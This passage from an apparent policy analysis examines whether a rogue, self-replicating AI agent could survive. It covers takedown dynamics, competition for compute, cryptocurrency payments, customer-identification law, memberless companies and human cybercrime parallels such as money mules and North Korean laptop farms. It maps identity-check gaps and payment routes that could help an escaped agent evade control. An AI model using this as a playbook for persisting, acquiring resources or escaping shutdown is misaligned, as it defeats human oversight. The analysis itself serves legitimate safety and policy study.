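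Comparing the average rates at which copies are added and lost works only if copies are taken down one at a time. If one discovery exposes many copies, the operation loses both them and the income that would have paid for replacements. In the table, an operation starts with 100 copies and adds 0.08 new ones per copy per day. Each copy faces an average takedown risk of 0.05 a day in every row, and only the timing of takedowns differs.

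| How takedowns arrive | Copies left after 90 days |
|---|---:|
| One at a time | about 1,490 |
| Half of all copies, every 10 days | about 260 |
| 90% of all copies, every 18 days | about 1 |
| All copies, every 20 days | 0 |

In the third row, 100 copies grow to 422 in 18 days, and the takedown then leaves 42. After five rounds almost no copies remain, even though the average rate of new copies is well above the average takedown rate. Police who wait until they can shut down most of an operation at once may do better than police who shut down each copy as they find it. But every copy left running while they wait can do harm and pay for more copies.

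A new operation could also die out through bad luck. If new copies and takedowns both arrive at random at the rates above, an operation that starts with one copy has a 0.05/0.08, or 63%, chance of dying out. If it starts with ten copies that share no weakness, the chance falls to about 1%. Acting early is therefore much more effective than acting late.

Wijk's separate cells are a way of moving from the bottom rows of the table to the top one. He assumed that each cell would have enough skilled labour to work out its own security, so that methods used against one would not work on the rest. This may be hard to achieve, even if the cells make their decisions separately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), notes that even distinct AI models tend to fail in similar ways. For example, prompts that defeat one model's safeguards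 often work on others. Cells that chose their own suppliers and hiding places might likewise make similar choices.

A zero in the table also doesn't mean that the operation could never return. The table counts only running copies, and a stored copy of the weights costs little to keep. A sympathiser, or a small program on a cheap server, could start it again. Segerie was right that eradication is much harder than suppression. But each restart returns the operation to one or a few copies, when bad luck is most likely to end it.

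### Better-funded rivals

In July 2026, critics of the rogue-agent scenario argued that a rogue agent has to outbid everyone else who wants the same computing power, and that many of them have more money and better models. AI companies sign purchase agreements in advance, get bulk discounts and keep their servers busy, so a rogue agent pays more for each hour of computing and gets less out of it. On this view, an agent's earnings depend on how good it is relative to the competition. One critic gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Someone who had it to themselves in 2011 could probably have become rich, but a business built on it today would quickly lose to competitors with newer models.

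A simpler version of the argument had appeared in the 2024 debate. It held that companies would run profitable agents under human control long before any agent ran by itself. Competition among these companies would lower the price of AI work or raise the price of compute until little profit was left, so an independent agent would be unable to earn enough to keep running.

The earlier figures illustrate this. A company that keeps 300 agents busy on a large model pays 1.33 dollars an hour for each. A rogue operation that rents 24 processors for its smaller model and finds work for only ten agents pays 6 dollars an hour for each. If competition brings the price of an hour's work down to 2 dollars, the company makes a profit and the rogue operation loses 4 dollars per agent per hour. The rogue operation could reduce its costs by using a cheap shared model, but its work would then be worse or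 slower.

One reply is that models are getting cheaper, and hardware that ran a weak model two years ago can indeed run a much better one now. But cheaper models also help the agent's rivals, and they don't restore its profit margin if the price of the work falls just as fast. They do weaken the chokepoint, because once a useful model fits on a gaming card or an ordinary laptop, the agent no longer needs to rent from a data centre. Nobody can then cut it off by monitoring sales of advanced chips.

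Another reply is that an agent can steal compute. The economic argument compares what competitors pay for it, and a thief pays almost nothing. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had broken into. Criminals also trade in stolen access to hosted models. An agent that doesn't pay for processors could break even on the 200 dollars a week that the blogging agent made, or with no income.

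Critics answered that a server able to run one of the largest models earns its owner good money, so the owner will notice when it slows down and will wipe it if necessary. People neglect old office computers and home machines, but these can run only small models. If that is right, stolen machines could support many weak agents more easily than a few strong ones. One critic forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power that people use to run AI models. Even 1% would allow a far larger operation than any that participants in the 2024 debate thought likely to survive.

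The objection is strongest against an operation that tries to compete with the leading AI companies, and weaker against one that only tries to keep running. Much freelance work still sells at prices set by what humans charge, which can be far above the cost of running a model. An agent could support itself on the difference until competition from human-controlled agents lowered those prices. It could also turn to crime, where law-abiding companies wouldn't compete with it. Qu and colleagues expect some agents to do this even if their developers intended honest work, because illegal work may pay better. These agents would still have to compete with human criminals who have identity papers as well as the same models.

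### Paying without a bank

Everything so far assumes that an agent can pay a seller once it has found one. Banks can block the payment, but Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency removes that chokepoint. They regard blockchain access as a step towards self-replication, since an agent can exchange coins for computing power.

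Marino and Juels say that control remains possible where cryptocurrency connects to the rest of the economy, such as at exchanges, cash machines that convert it, and companies that hold customers' keys. But some exchanges check identities badly, and others operate from countries with little regulation.

An agent may not need an exchange, since it can pay a host directly if the host accepts cryptocurrency. The host still has to pay for electricity and premises, usually in ordinary money, so it will probably use an exchange itself. That exchange checks the identity of the host, which may be a properly registered company, and learns little about the host's customers. Checks on exchanges can therefore put pressure on the host, but they won't reveal an AI customer unless the host keeps useful records and hands them over.

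Whether an operation's funds can be frozen also depends on the coin. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, which is true of a coin such as bitcoin but not of the main stablecoins. The IC3 survey, which Juels helped edit, notes that the issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. It also finds that agents' payment systems rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins because their value is predictable. An operation could keep its reserves in bitcoin instead and risk a fall in its price. If it held a month's rent for 24 processors and the price fell by 30%, it would lose nine days of running time.

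The IC3 survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape and replicate. The survey considers it an open research question how to detect and stop such agents on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party can intervene.

Yet the same survey expresses doubt about how much a wallet does for an agent. It distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when others try to interfere. A wallet provides neither, and software can already make automatic payments through ordinary financial systems.

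These two positions are compatible, because the warning concerns agents that have much more than a wallet. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, describes what else they might have. An agent can already buy answers from open-weight models with cryptocurrency, without opening an account. It can also run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program. The paper concludes that such an agent is unstoppable.

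That conclusion goes too far for any one machine. Protected hardware can stop the owner from altering the agent, but the owner can still switch the machine off. A public blockchain is much harder to shut down because thousands of computers run it, but today's blockchains can't do the computation that a large language model requires. The agent can therefore keep its money on a system that is hard to shut down, but its model has to run on hardware that somebody owns. It could get around this only by having enough separate hosts, so its survival would again depend on whether it could make new copies faster than existing ones were taken down.

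Decentralised markets, in which people rent out their own processors, may make those hosts cheaper to find. The IC3 survey reports that these markets can charge substantially less than comparable cloud companies, and that small jobs, including running a model, should cost less there. It also notes that slow connections between machines can cancel the saving on large jobs, and that nobody has made the systematic comparisons needed to say when. An agent with a model that fits on one machine would gain most from these markets. An agent that needed 24 closely connected processors would still need something like a data centre, whose owner would be easier to find and to put under a legal duty to check customers.

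## What law and contracts require of a customer

The owner of a US data centre has no general legal duty to identify its customers. Banks have had such a duty for decades, and companies that sell domain names have a weaker one. These duties fall on the supplier, which can lose its licence or be fined for breaching them. The supplier's liability matters because the usual threats against a customer who lies, such as prosecution, have little effect on software.

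### Cloud accounts and chips

The US government has tried to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed that American cloud companies set up customer identification programmes. It also proposed special measures to restrict access for people who use American servers for cyberattacks. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, lists the main proposed duties for providers: verifying the identity of their foreign customers, making sure that foreign resellers run similar programmes, and reporting certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with attacks. Only foreign customers would have to prove who they were, so an agent that passed as an American customer would escape the full check.

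AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government on 8 December 2026 to require customer checks, which he argued would add a layer of protection around open-weight models. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes a milder congressional bill from June that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

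The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a narrower rule in November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will sell a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future chips.

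A rogue AI operation would probably be too small to come under this rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The 24 processors that would run one very large model come to about 3% of the threshold, and the 160 in Wijk's example to about 21%. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a rogue AI operation has none. Still, a data centre operator that starts asking who owns its customers might notice if a customer has no owner.

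Export controls apply to chips bought outright only if the chips cross a border or change hands abroad, so selling a few processors to a buyer inside the United States needs no export licence. The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them.

EU law is no stricter about who rents a server. The NIS2 directive of 2022 sets security standards for cloud companies, but its rules on customers' identities apply only to domain names. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. The company can accept reports and remove content without knowing its customer's name.

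Contracts fill part of this gap. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement requires a working email address and a valid payment method. The customer also declares it can legally enter into contracts, or that it has authority to sign for a company. Amazon can suspend the account immediately on notice if it decides the customer's use could be fraudulent or is a security risk. An agent with no company behind it could not truthfully make the declaration, but a false declaration has consequences only if somebody notices it.

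The means of payment may do more to identify a customer than the customer's declaration does. A bank has usually identified the holder of a credit card, so a cloud company that accepts only cards relies on the bank's check. A host that accepts cryptocurrency loses that check. Both kinds of company can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, without waiting for a court, but the contract doesn't oblige them to look for grounds for suspicion.

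### Domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates domain names and sets terms for the registrars that sell them. Its standard contract gives a registrar 15 days after a sale to confirm the buyer's email address or telephone number by getting a reply. If nobody replies, the registrar must check the details by hand or suspend the name. A reply shows only that someone can read the inbox or answer the phone, which an AI agent can also do.

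Since April 2024, ICANN has required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse when they have actionable evidence that a domain name is being used for malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing or similar attacks. Registries have a matching duty. A criminal operation could therefore lose its domain names quickly once victims complained. The change would not affect an agent that sold honest translations under an invented name, unless the registrar found out that its contact details were false.

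Article 28 of the NIS2 directive goes further on accuracy. EU countries must require registries and registrars to keep a database of each domain holder's name, email address and telephone number, publish their procedures for verifying these details, and answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. But the directive's preamble asks them to verify at least one means of contact, which is close to what ICANN already requires. The directive leaves national law and the registries to decide whether to ask for identity documents and what to do when the details prove false. ICANN's contracts don't cover country endings such as .de or .uk, so an agent would find different checks under different endings.

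### Payments and the self-custodial wallet

Banks have the strictest duties. A US bank must collect a person's name, address, date of birth and identification number before it opens an account, and verify who the customer is within a reasonable time. It must also have written procedures for refusing or closing the account, and for reporting the customer to the authorities, when it can't do so. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it, as well as one individual with significant responsibility for running it. An AI can't be that individual, even if the company has no owners. Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) lists a March 2027 proposal to revise these company checks.

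Cryptocurrency exchanges have similar duties in most large economies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" to them in 2019. The rule requires an exchange that sends coins for a customer to pass information about the sender and the recipient to the receiving exchange. FATF's standards take effect only when countries write them into national law. They don't cover transfers between two self-custodial wallets, because no company is involved that could carry out the check.

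The EU applies the travel rule to transfers of any size that involve an exchange or similar company. It adds a check on transfers above 1,000 euros to or from a self-custodial wallet. The table shows how this would affect an agent that kept its money in such a wallet.

| What the agent does | Regulated company involved | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes bitcoin from a client's own wallet | None | Nothing |
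| Pays a host's own wallet | None | Nothing |
| Pays 2,000 euros in bitcoin into a host's exchange account | The host's exchange | Record who sent the coins, and check whether the host controls the sending wallet |
| Sells bitcoin for euros through an exchange | The agent's exchange | Verify the agent's identity as a customer |

An agent that earns and spends only in bitcoin could stay in the first two rows if its clients and suppliers also used their own wallets. In the third row, the exchange will probably ask the host who sent the money. The host can pass on only the name the agent gave it, but that name and a wallet address in the exchange's records may still help investigators.

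Every stablecoin transfer still depends on a company, the coin's issuer. The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, allows an issuer to operate only if it can obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy its coins or block their transfer. A foreign issuer must meet the same condition before American exchanges can offer its coins. The order must identify the coins or accounts but need not name their holder, so a court could freeze an AI agent's balance without working out who or what owned it.

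The Act is much weaker as an identity check, because it makes issuers identify their own account holders, and an agent that receives coins from a client has no account with the issuer. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), proposed in June by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators, would set out the details. In July, Debevoise found no date for a final version.

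The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires the issuer of a coin pegged to a single currency to be an authorised bank or electronic money firm, and to redeem the coins at face value. It lets regulators ask for assets to be frozen in cases of market abuse but, unlike American law, has no general requirement that every issuer build in the ability to freeze. EU sanctions law separately obliges companies to freeze the funds of listed people and organisations. This would apply to a rogue AI operation only if it were listed or acting for someone who was.

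### A company with no members

Software can't own property or be a party to a contract, but it can make contracts for somebody else. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract between the people or companies using them, even if no person has looked at it. Courts also look for a human or a company to hold responsible when AI does harm. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot.

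The legal scholar Shawn Bayern found a possible way around this in *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He argued that Bitcoin could make software "independently wealthy" and that a limited liability company (LLC) could give it a legal form. An LLC is a common type of American business whose owners, called members, can set almost any rules for it in an operating agreement.

In this method, a person sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The person then transfers the program and any equipment to the company and resigns, leaving the company with no members and an agreement that still requires it to follow the program. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the standpoint of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood.

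*The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains why this might work. Contracts can attach legal effects to almost any observable event, including a program's output. If an agreement commits a company to buy a server whenever a program prints "buy", the program in effect controls that purchase. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) concludes that software can in this way enter contracts, own property, sue and be sued, or come very close to doing so.

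One objection is that an LLC needs members. The model statute that many US states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without any. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this rule, and that two LLCs could own each other if it can't. Others expect judges to block the arrangement because it is so far outside legal experience, or because the judges fear what AI might do with it. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) rejects these objections too. But Bayern's case depends on his reading of the statutes, and a judge faced with a company run by a criminal AI would have strong reasons to read them differently.

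Other countries may have stricter rules. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. Even in the United States, the company needs a human founder willing to carry out the four steps. An agent that somebody deliberately released might already have one, but an agent that escaped from a developer would have to find one. To get a tax number, the company would then have to name an individual as the responsible party on the application form. A bank would also ask for a person.

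If the arrangement held up, it might help a rogue AI operation mainly by reducing how much it had to lie. The company could hold a cloud account in its own name, and the agent could plausibly declare that it had authority to sign. The company could also sue a client who refused to pay, so an honest operation would no longer face one of the disadvantages of being illegal. But the company's creditors could sue it, and a state could dissolve it.

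In the newspaper article *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki (2018) describes a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. In a law review article of the same name, he argues that this is dangerous because a company gives the algorithm an identity that hides what it is. According to LoPucki, algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and companies can easily move to another jurisdiction. Governments also compete to attract companies, so a country or state that banned algorithmic control would lose business to others and might achieve little.

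LoPucki also points out that governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register, or whether any human does. This is probably the most important point for a rogue AI operation. It makes Bayern's four steps less necessary, because an agent could get much the same benefit from an ordinary company whose owner on paper had sold it, lost interest, or never existed.

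### The US retreat on company owners

The United States briefly required tens of millions of businesses to tell FinCEN which individuals owned or controlled them. The requirement took effect in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 to combat anonymous shell companies. A company run by an AI would have had to name a person, and knowingly filing a false report was a crime.

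In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, including shell companies, from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already filed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, and only about owners who are not US persons.

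The reporting rule would have done little to stop an operation, which could have filed an invented name or paid someone to lend a real one. It would have been useful as evidence, because investigators with one suspicious company could have looked up the person named and then searched for other companies with the same name. This would have increased linkage between companies, in the sense used earlier. A bank still has to ask who owns and runs a company before opening an account, so the loss of the rule matters most for companies that never use a bank.

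### Registering agents instead of banning them

All these duties are written for customers who are people, or companies with people behind them. In September 2026 Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the law should accommodate agents with no person or company behind them. He expects self-funding agents to appear whatever governments do, and thinks some of them will contribute to society. He argues that banning them all would keep the honest ones from working lawfully and push them into crime. He compares this to the war on drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the drug trade's harms.

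His alternative is to register them with the permanent identifiers mentioned earlier, which would work much like American Social Security numbers. The other side of a deal could see whom an agent worked for. An agent that worked for nobody could still trade until a crime got it blacklisted and its assets frozen. Human users would need identifiers too, though Ball wants to protect anonymous speech. He would not allow anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing power, or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA. Agents without an owner would also face limits on buying houses and operating machinery.

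The drug comparison holds only if honest work pays well enough that agents want to keep it. Ball himself expects competition among agents to push the price of online gig work down to subsistence level, and he thinks crime is sometimes much more profitable. If so, legal permission alone would keep few agents honest, and the scheme would depend on the threat of losing access to suppliers and savings.

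That threat is weaker for software than for people. A blacklisted agent could start a new copy of itself and register it as a newcomer, while a person can't easily discard a Social Security number and start again. Ball considers attaching the identifier to the model instead, so that enough crimes by copies of one model would get all its ownerless copies blacklisted. He suggests that this would give agents working at AI companies a reason to make the next models behave well. It would also punish honest agents for crimes committed by other copies. A supplier that rents out a bare machine can't easily tell which model its customer is running, and if the model is open-weight, the customer may have altered it.

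Qu and colleagues suggest a limited form of legal personality that could make starting again more expensive. The law would let people sue and fine an agent, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it human-like rights. In the earlier example, a copy that cost 25,000 dollars to set up could pay for its replacement before somebody shut it down, but one that cost 45,000 could not. A 20,000-dollar bond, forfeited if the copy was caught, would raise the cost from the first figure to the second. An honest copy would get its bond back when it closed. The bond works only if the suppliers an agent needs refuse customers who haven't posted one.

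Legal personality could also protect the wrong people. Qu and colleagues warn that a developer might set up an agent so that the agent takes the blame. For example, a developer who collected the surplus from a family of copies could tell a victim to sue the copies, which might have almost nothing left. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, but anyone who materially enabled the deployment or benefited from it would remain liable for harm, especially if they left out required safeguards. This approach works better when the developer is known than when the developer is anonymous.

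Another proposal, from Arbel and co-authors (2026), is the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. The company would hold the computing power and other resources its AIs need, so those in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and co-authors expect such companies to become stable entities that respond to the threat of liability. Every agent in an A-corp would have an owner whom a court could find, but an agent with no owner could not join. Requiring all agents to belong to an A-corp would therefore amount to the ban that Ball opposes.

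Work on agent identifiers has begun on a smaller scale. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, can mark individual accounts behind a shared AI agent with a scrambled code, so that a site can block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses that agent. A coalition of unnamed members is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Such a code identifies an account held with the company that runs the agent, so it would not cover an agent that runs itself.

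Registration would also do little to stop people who release agents out of conviction or malice. Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce deployments by those who obey the law, while others continue to deploy agents anonymously. An unregistered agent would look for suppliers that didn't ask for an identifier, and US cloud companies still have no general duty to ask even human customers for one.

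## Where human cybercriminals depend on legitimate firms

A supplier's duty to check its customers does little to stop criminals who can easily switch to another supplier. To find out when switching is easy, researchers have traced all the services that criminal businesses use. They found that servers, domain names and stolen passwords were plentiful. Getting paid was harder, because the criminals needed a bank that would deal with them or a person who would let them use his or her name.

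### From the spam email to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied online shops that advertised through spam and sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They wanted to know how many suppliers a shop could choose from at each step between the email and the sale.

In October 2010, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising an online shop that sold Viagra. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar. A server in China directed visitors to the shop, a server in Brazil hosted it, and a site with a Turkish address took the payment details. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

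To trace the shops, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam. Their automated browsers visited the domains behind 98% of these links, and software grouped the pages that looked alike. The shops they studied used about 69,000 domain names but belonged to only 45 sales organisations and brands. The larger organisations handled payment and delivery, and typically paid the spammer who brought in the customer 30 to 50% of each sale.

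The researchers could not identify a shop's bank from its web pages, so they attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them its records for 76 of the purchases, which identified only 13 banks that collected money for the shops. The researchers then assumed that each organisation used the same bank for all its shops, and weighted the banks by how much spam advertised those shops.

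| What the shop needed | How concentrated supply was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% | Under $1 when bought in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% | From $30 a month, with thousands of providers |
| Goods | 13 suppliers shipped the physical purchases | Probably easy to find |
| Card payments | Three banks had over 95% | Set-up fees and days or weeks of checks |

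Domain registration was concentrated too, but a shop that lost its registrar could cheaply move to another. Replacing a bank required approval from the new bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Some processors let merchants use the processor's own account, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that would do so in under five days. These processors also held back some of the merchant's money to cover later problems.

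The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many of the sales organisations changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that was not on the original list, so their choice was evidently limited to a small group of banks.

Most shops also told the card networks accurately what they sold. All the software purchases carried the code for software shops, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the code for pharmacies. The researchers suggest this is because Visa imposes large fines on banks whose merchants use the wrong code. Fines on banks could therefore influence sellers whom Western police would have struggled to reach.

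The 95% figure is a share of spam, not sales, and covers only three kinds of goods in 2010. It also depends on how customers paid. Only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western shoppers, so the shops needed banks that belonged to those networks. A rogue AI operation that sold to the public by card would need one too. An operation that sold through a freelance platform would rely on the platform's payment system, and one that took only cryptocurrency would need no card network but would have fewer customers.

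### Money mules and reversible transfers

Thieves who break into bank accounts also have trouble getting the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stolen passwords are worth little without money mules. The argument starts from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and many banks refund the whole amount.

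A bank that promises refunds for theft has to be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could move money untraceably to another account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. For payments that can't be reversed, the bank makes it harder for customers to deny sending the money. To send money by Western Union, for example, a customer had to appear in person, show identification and sign.

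A thief with a stolen password can therefore make only reversible transfers. The mule accepts one of these and sends on an irreversible payment. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained, so the thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule can't pay, a bank takes the loss.

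Small transfers don't offer an easy way around this. A thief who takes $10,000 in $10 transfers has to make 1,000 of them. To have an even chance of going unnoticed, the thief needs the chance of detection to be below 0.07% for each transfer.

Mules seem to have been much scarcer than stolen passwords. Researchers watched a single network of hijacked computers collect 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most were useful for only one transfer. At that rate, the thieves would have needed some 300,000 mules a year to use every password. The technology company Cisco estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that a mule could handle. Sellers also offered stolen credentials for 5% of the account balance or less, which makes sense only if emptying an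 account is harder than stealing the credentials.

This evidence is old and partly indirect. Florêncio and Herley stress that their prices come from advertisements and that nobody had observed the sales. According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect. His objection affects the claim about who loses the money more than the claim that thieves need mules. Banks often reversed thefts from businesses too. For example, one company recovered $1.8 million of the $2 million it lost.

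A rogue AI operation that stole from bank accounts would need money mules, as human criminals do. If each mule moved $8,100, the operation would need five or six new ones a month to rent the 24 processors that one very large model requires. It could write the recruitment messages itself, but each mule would be another person police could question.

### What cryptocurrency changed

A thief who steals from a bank account still needs a money mule to make the transfer final, because the bank can reverse it until somebody exchanges the money for something the bank can't take back. Buying cryptocurrency is only a newer way for the mule to do this. A thief who steals bitcoin doesn't need a mule for this, because nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. TodayOnChain's *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering* lists teams of money mules among the six types of service in these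 networks.

Thieves who steal cryptocurrency still have to find someone who will exchange it for ordinary money. In October 2026 North Korean hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), two stablecoin issuers froze about $1.8 billion of it within 40 minutes. About $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

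*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves then moved the coins through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. The analysis firm Elliptic thinks an ordinary program did this under human supervision. On 22 November, more than three weeks after the theft, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen amount at $2.85 billion and reported that another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. The thieves may simply have been waiting, but over a third of the haul had yet to leave those wallets even though software could move the coins within seconds.

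Specialists exchange the coins. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers bear the risk that somebody freezes the coins. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025. Another firm, TRM Labs, estimated their business at over $100 billion, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee, so the market's size is very uncertain.

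Some launderers use legitimate firms themselves. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who moved cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the large exchange HTX. Cryptocurrency has let some thieves replace many money mules, who can each make only one transfer, with a few brokers who handle large sums, but the brokers still need somewhere to sell the coins.

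The Binance theft is a poor guide to what would happen to a small operation. One month's rent for 24 processors is less than a fifty-thousandth of the $2.35 billion, and few investigators would watch such a small sum around the clock.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korean IT workers are probably the closest human parallel to an AI looking for paid work. They are skilled programmers who do remote jobs for foreign companies and send their wages to the North Korean government. They can't apply under their own names, because a UN resolution requires countries to send home most North Koreans who earn money there, and employers who hire them may be breaking the law.

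*Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint government warning published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how these workers hide their identities to get hired and paid. They open accounts on freelance platforms with forged documents or pictures of documents belonging to people in other countries. Other people may attend interviews for them. An employer often pays into a third person's bank account, and that person keeps a fee and sends on the rest.

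Some employers also send new staff a laptop and expect them to use it in the United States, so the workers pay Americans to keep these laptops at home, plugged in and set up for remote control. Police call such a home a laptop farm.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes a scheme in which remote IT workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. It ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and brought in more than $5 million. Kejia Wang managed the American side and supervised at least five other helpers, who kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes. He and another helper, Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies with bank accounts to receive the wages.

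The six American helpers received a total of nearly $700,000, about 14% of the revenue. The court sentenced one of the Wangs to nine years in prison and the other to seven years and eight months. Eight other defendants were still at large at the time. The authorities had seized 29 financial accounts, but these held only tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the money had already gone elsewhere.

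Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped IT workers carry out a job fraud scheme. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman charged them $176,850, about 1% of that. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

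Helpers therefore cost these schemes little money, but they could expose a great deal. When police searched Chapman's home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, with notes she had attached identifying the company and stolen identity for each. Linkage, as defined earlier, was extremely high because one search warrant could expose dozens of workers who might never have heard of each other.

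Later schemes may have spread this risk by keeping fewer laptops at each location. Searches in the Wang case recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices from eight locations, or about nine at each. In September 2026 police seized 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, or fewer than five per home (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Three sets of raids are too few to establish a trend. Spreading laptops out also requires more helpers. If each has a 2% chance of informing in a given year, as assumed earlier, 40 helpers would give a 55% chance of at least one informant a year.

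An FBI official said at Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea's government "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". This probably overstates how much the workers depend on Americans. Police can arrest helpers in Arizona far more easily than workers in China, so prosecuted cases mostly involve schemes with American helpers. A worker who takes small jobs on a freelance platform may need only someone else's documents and payment account.

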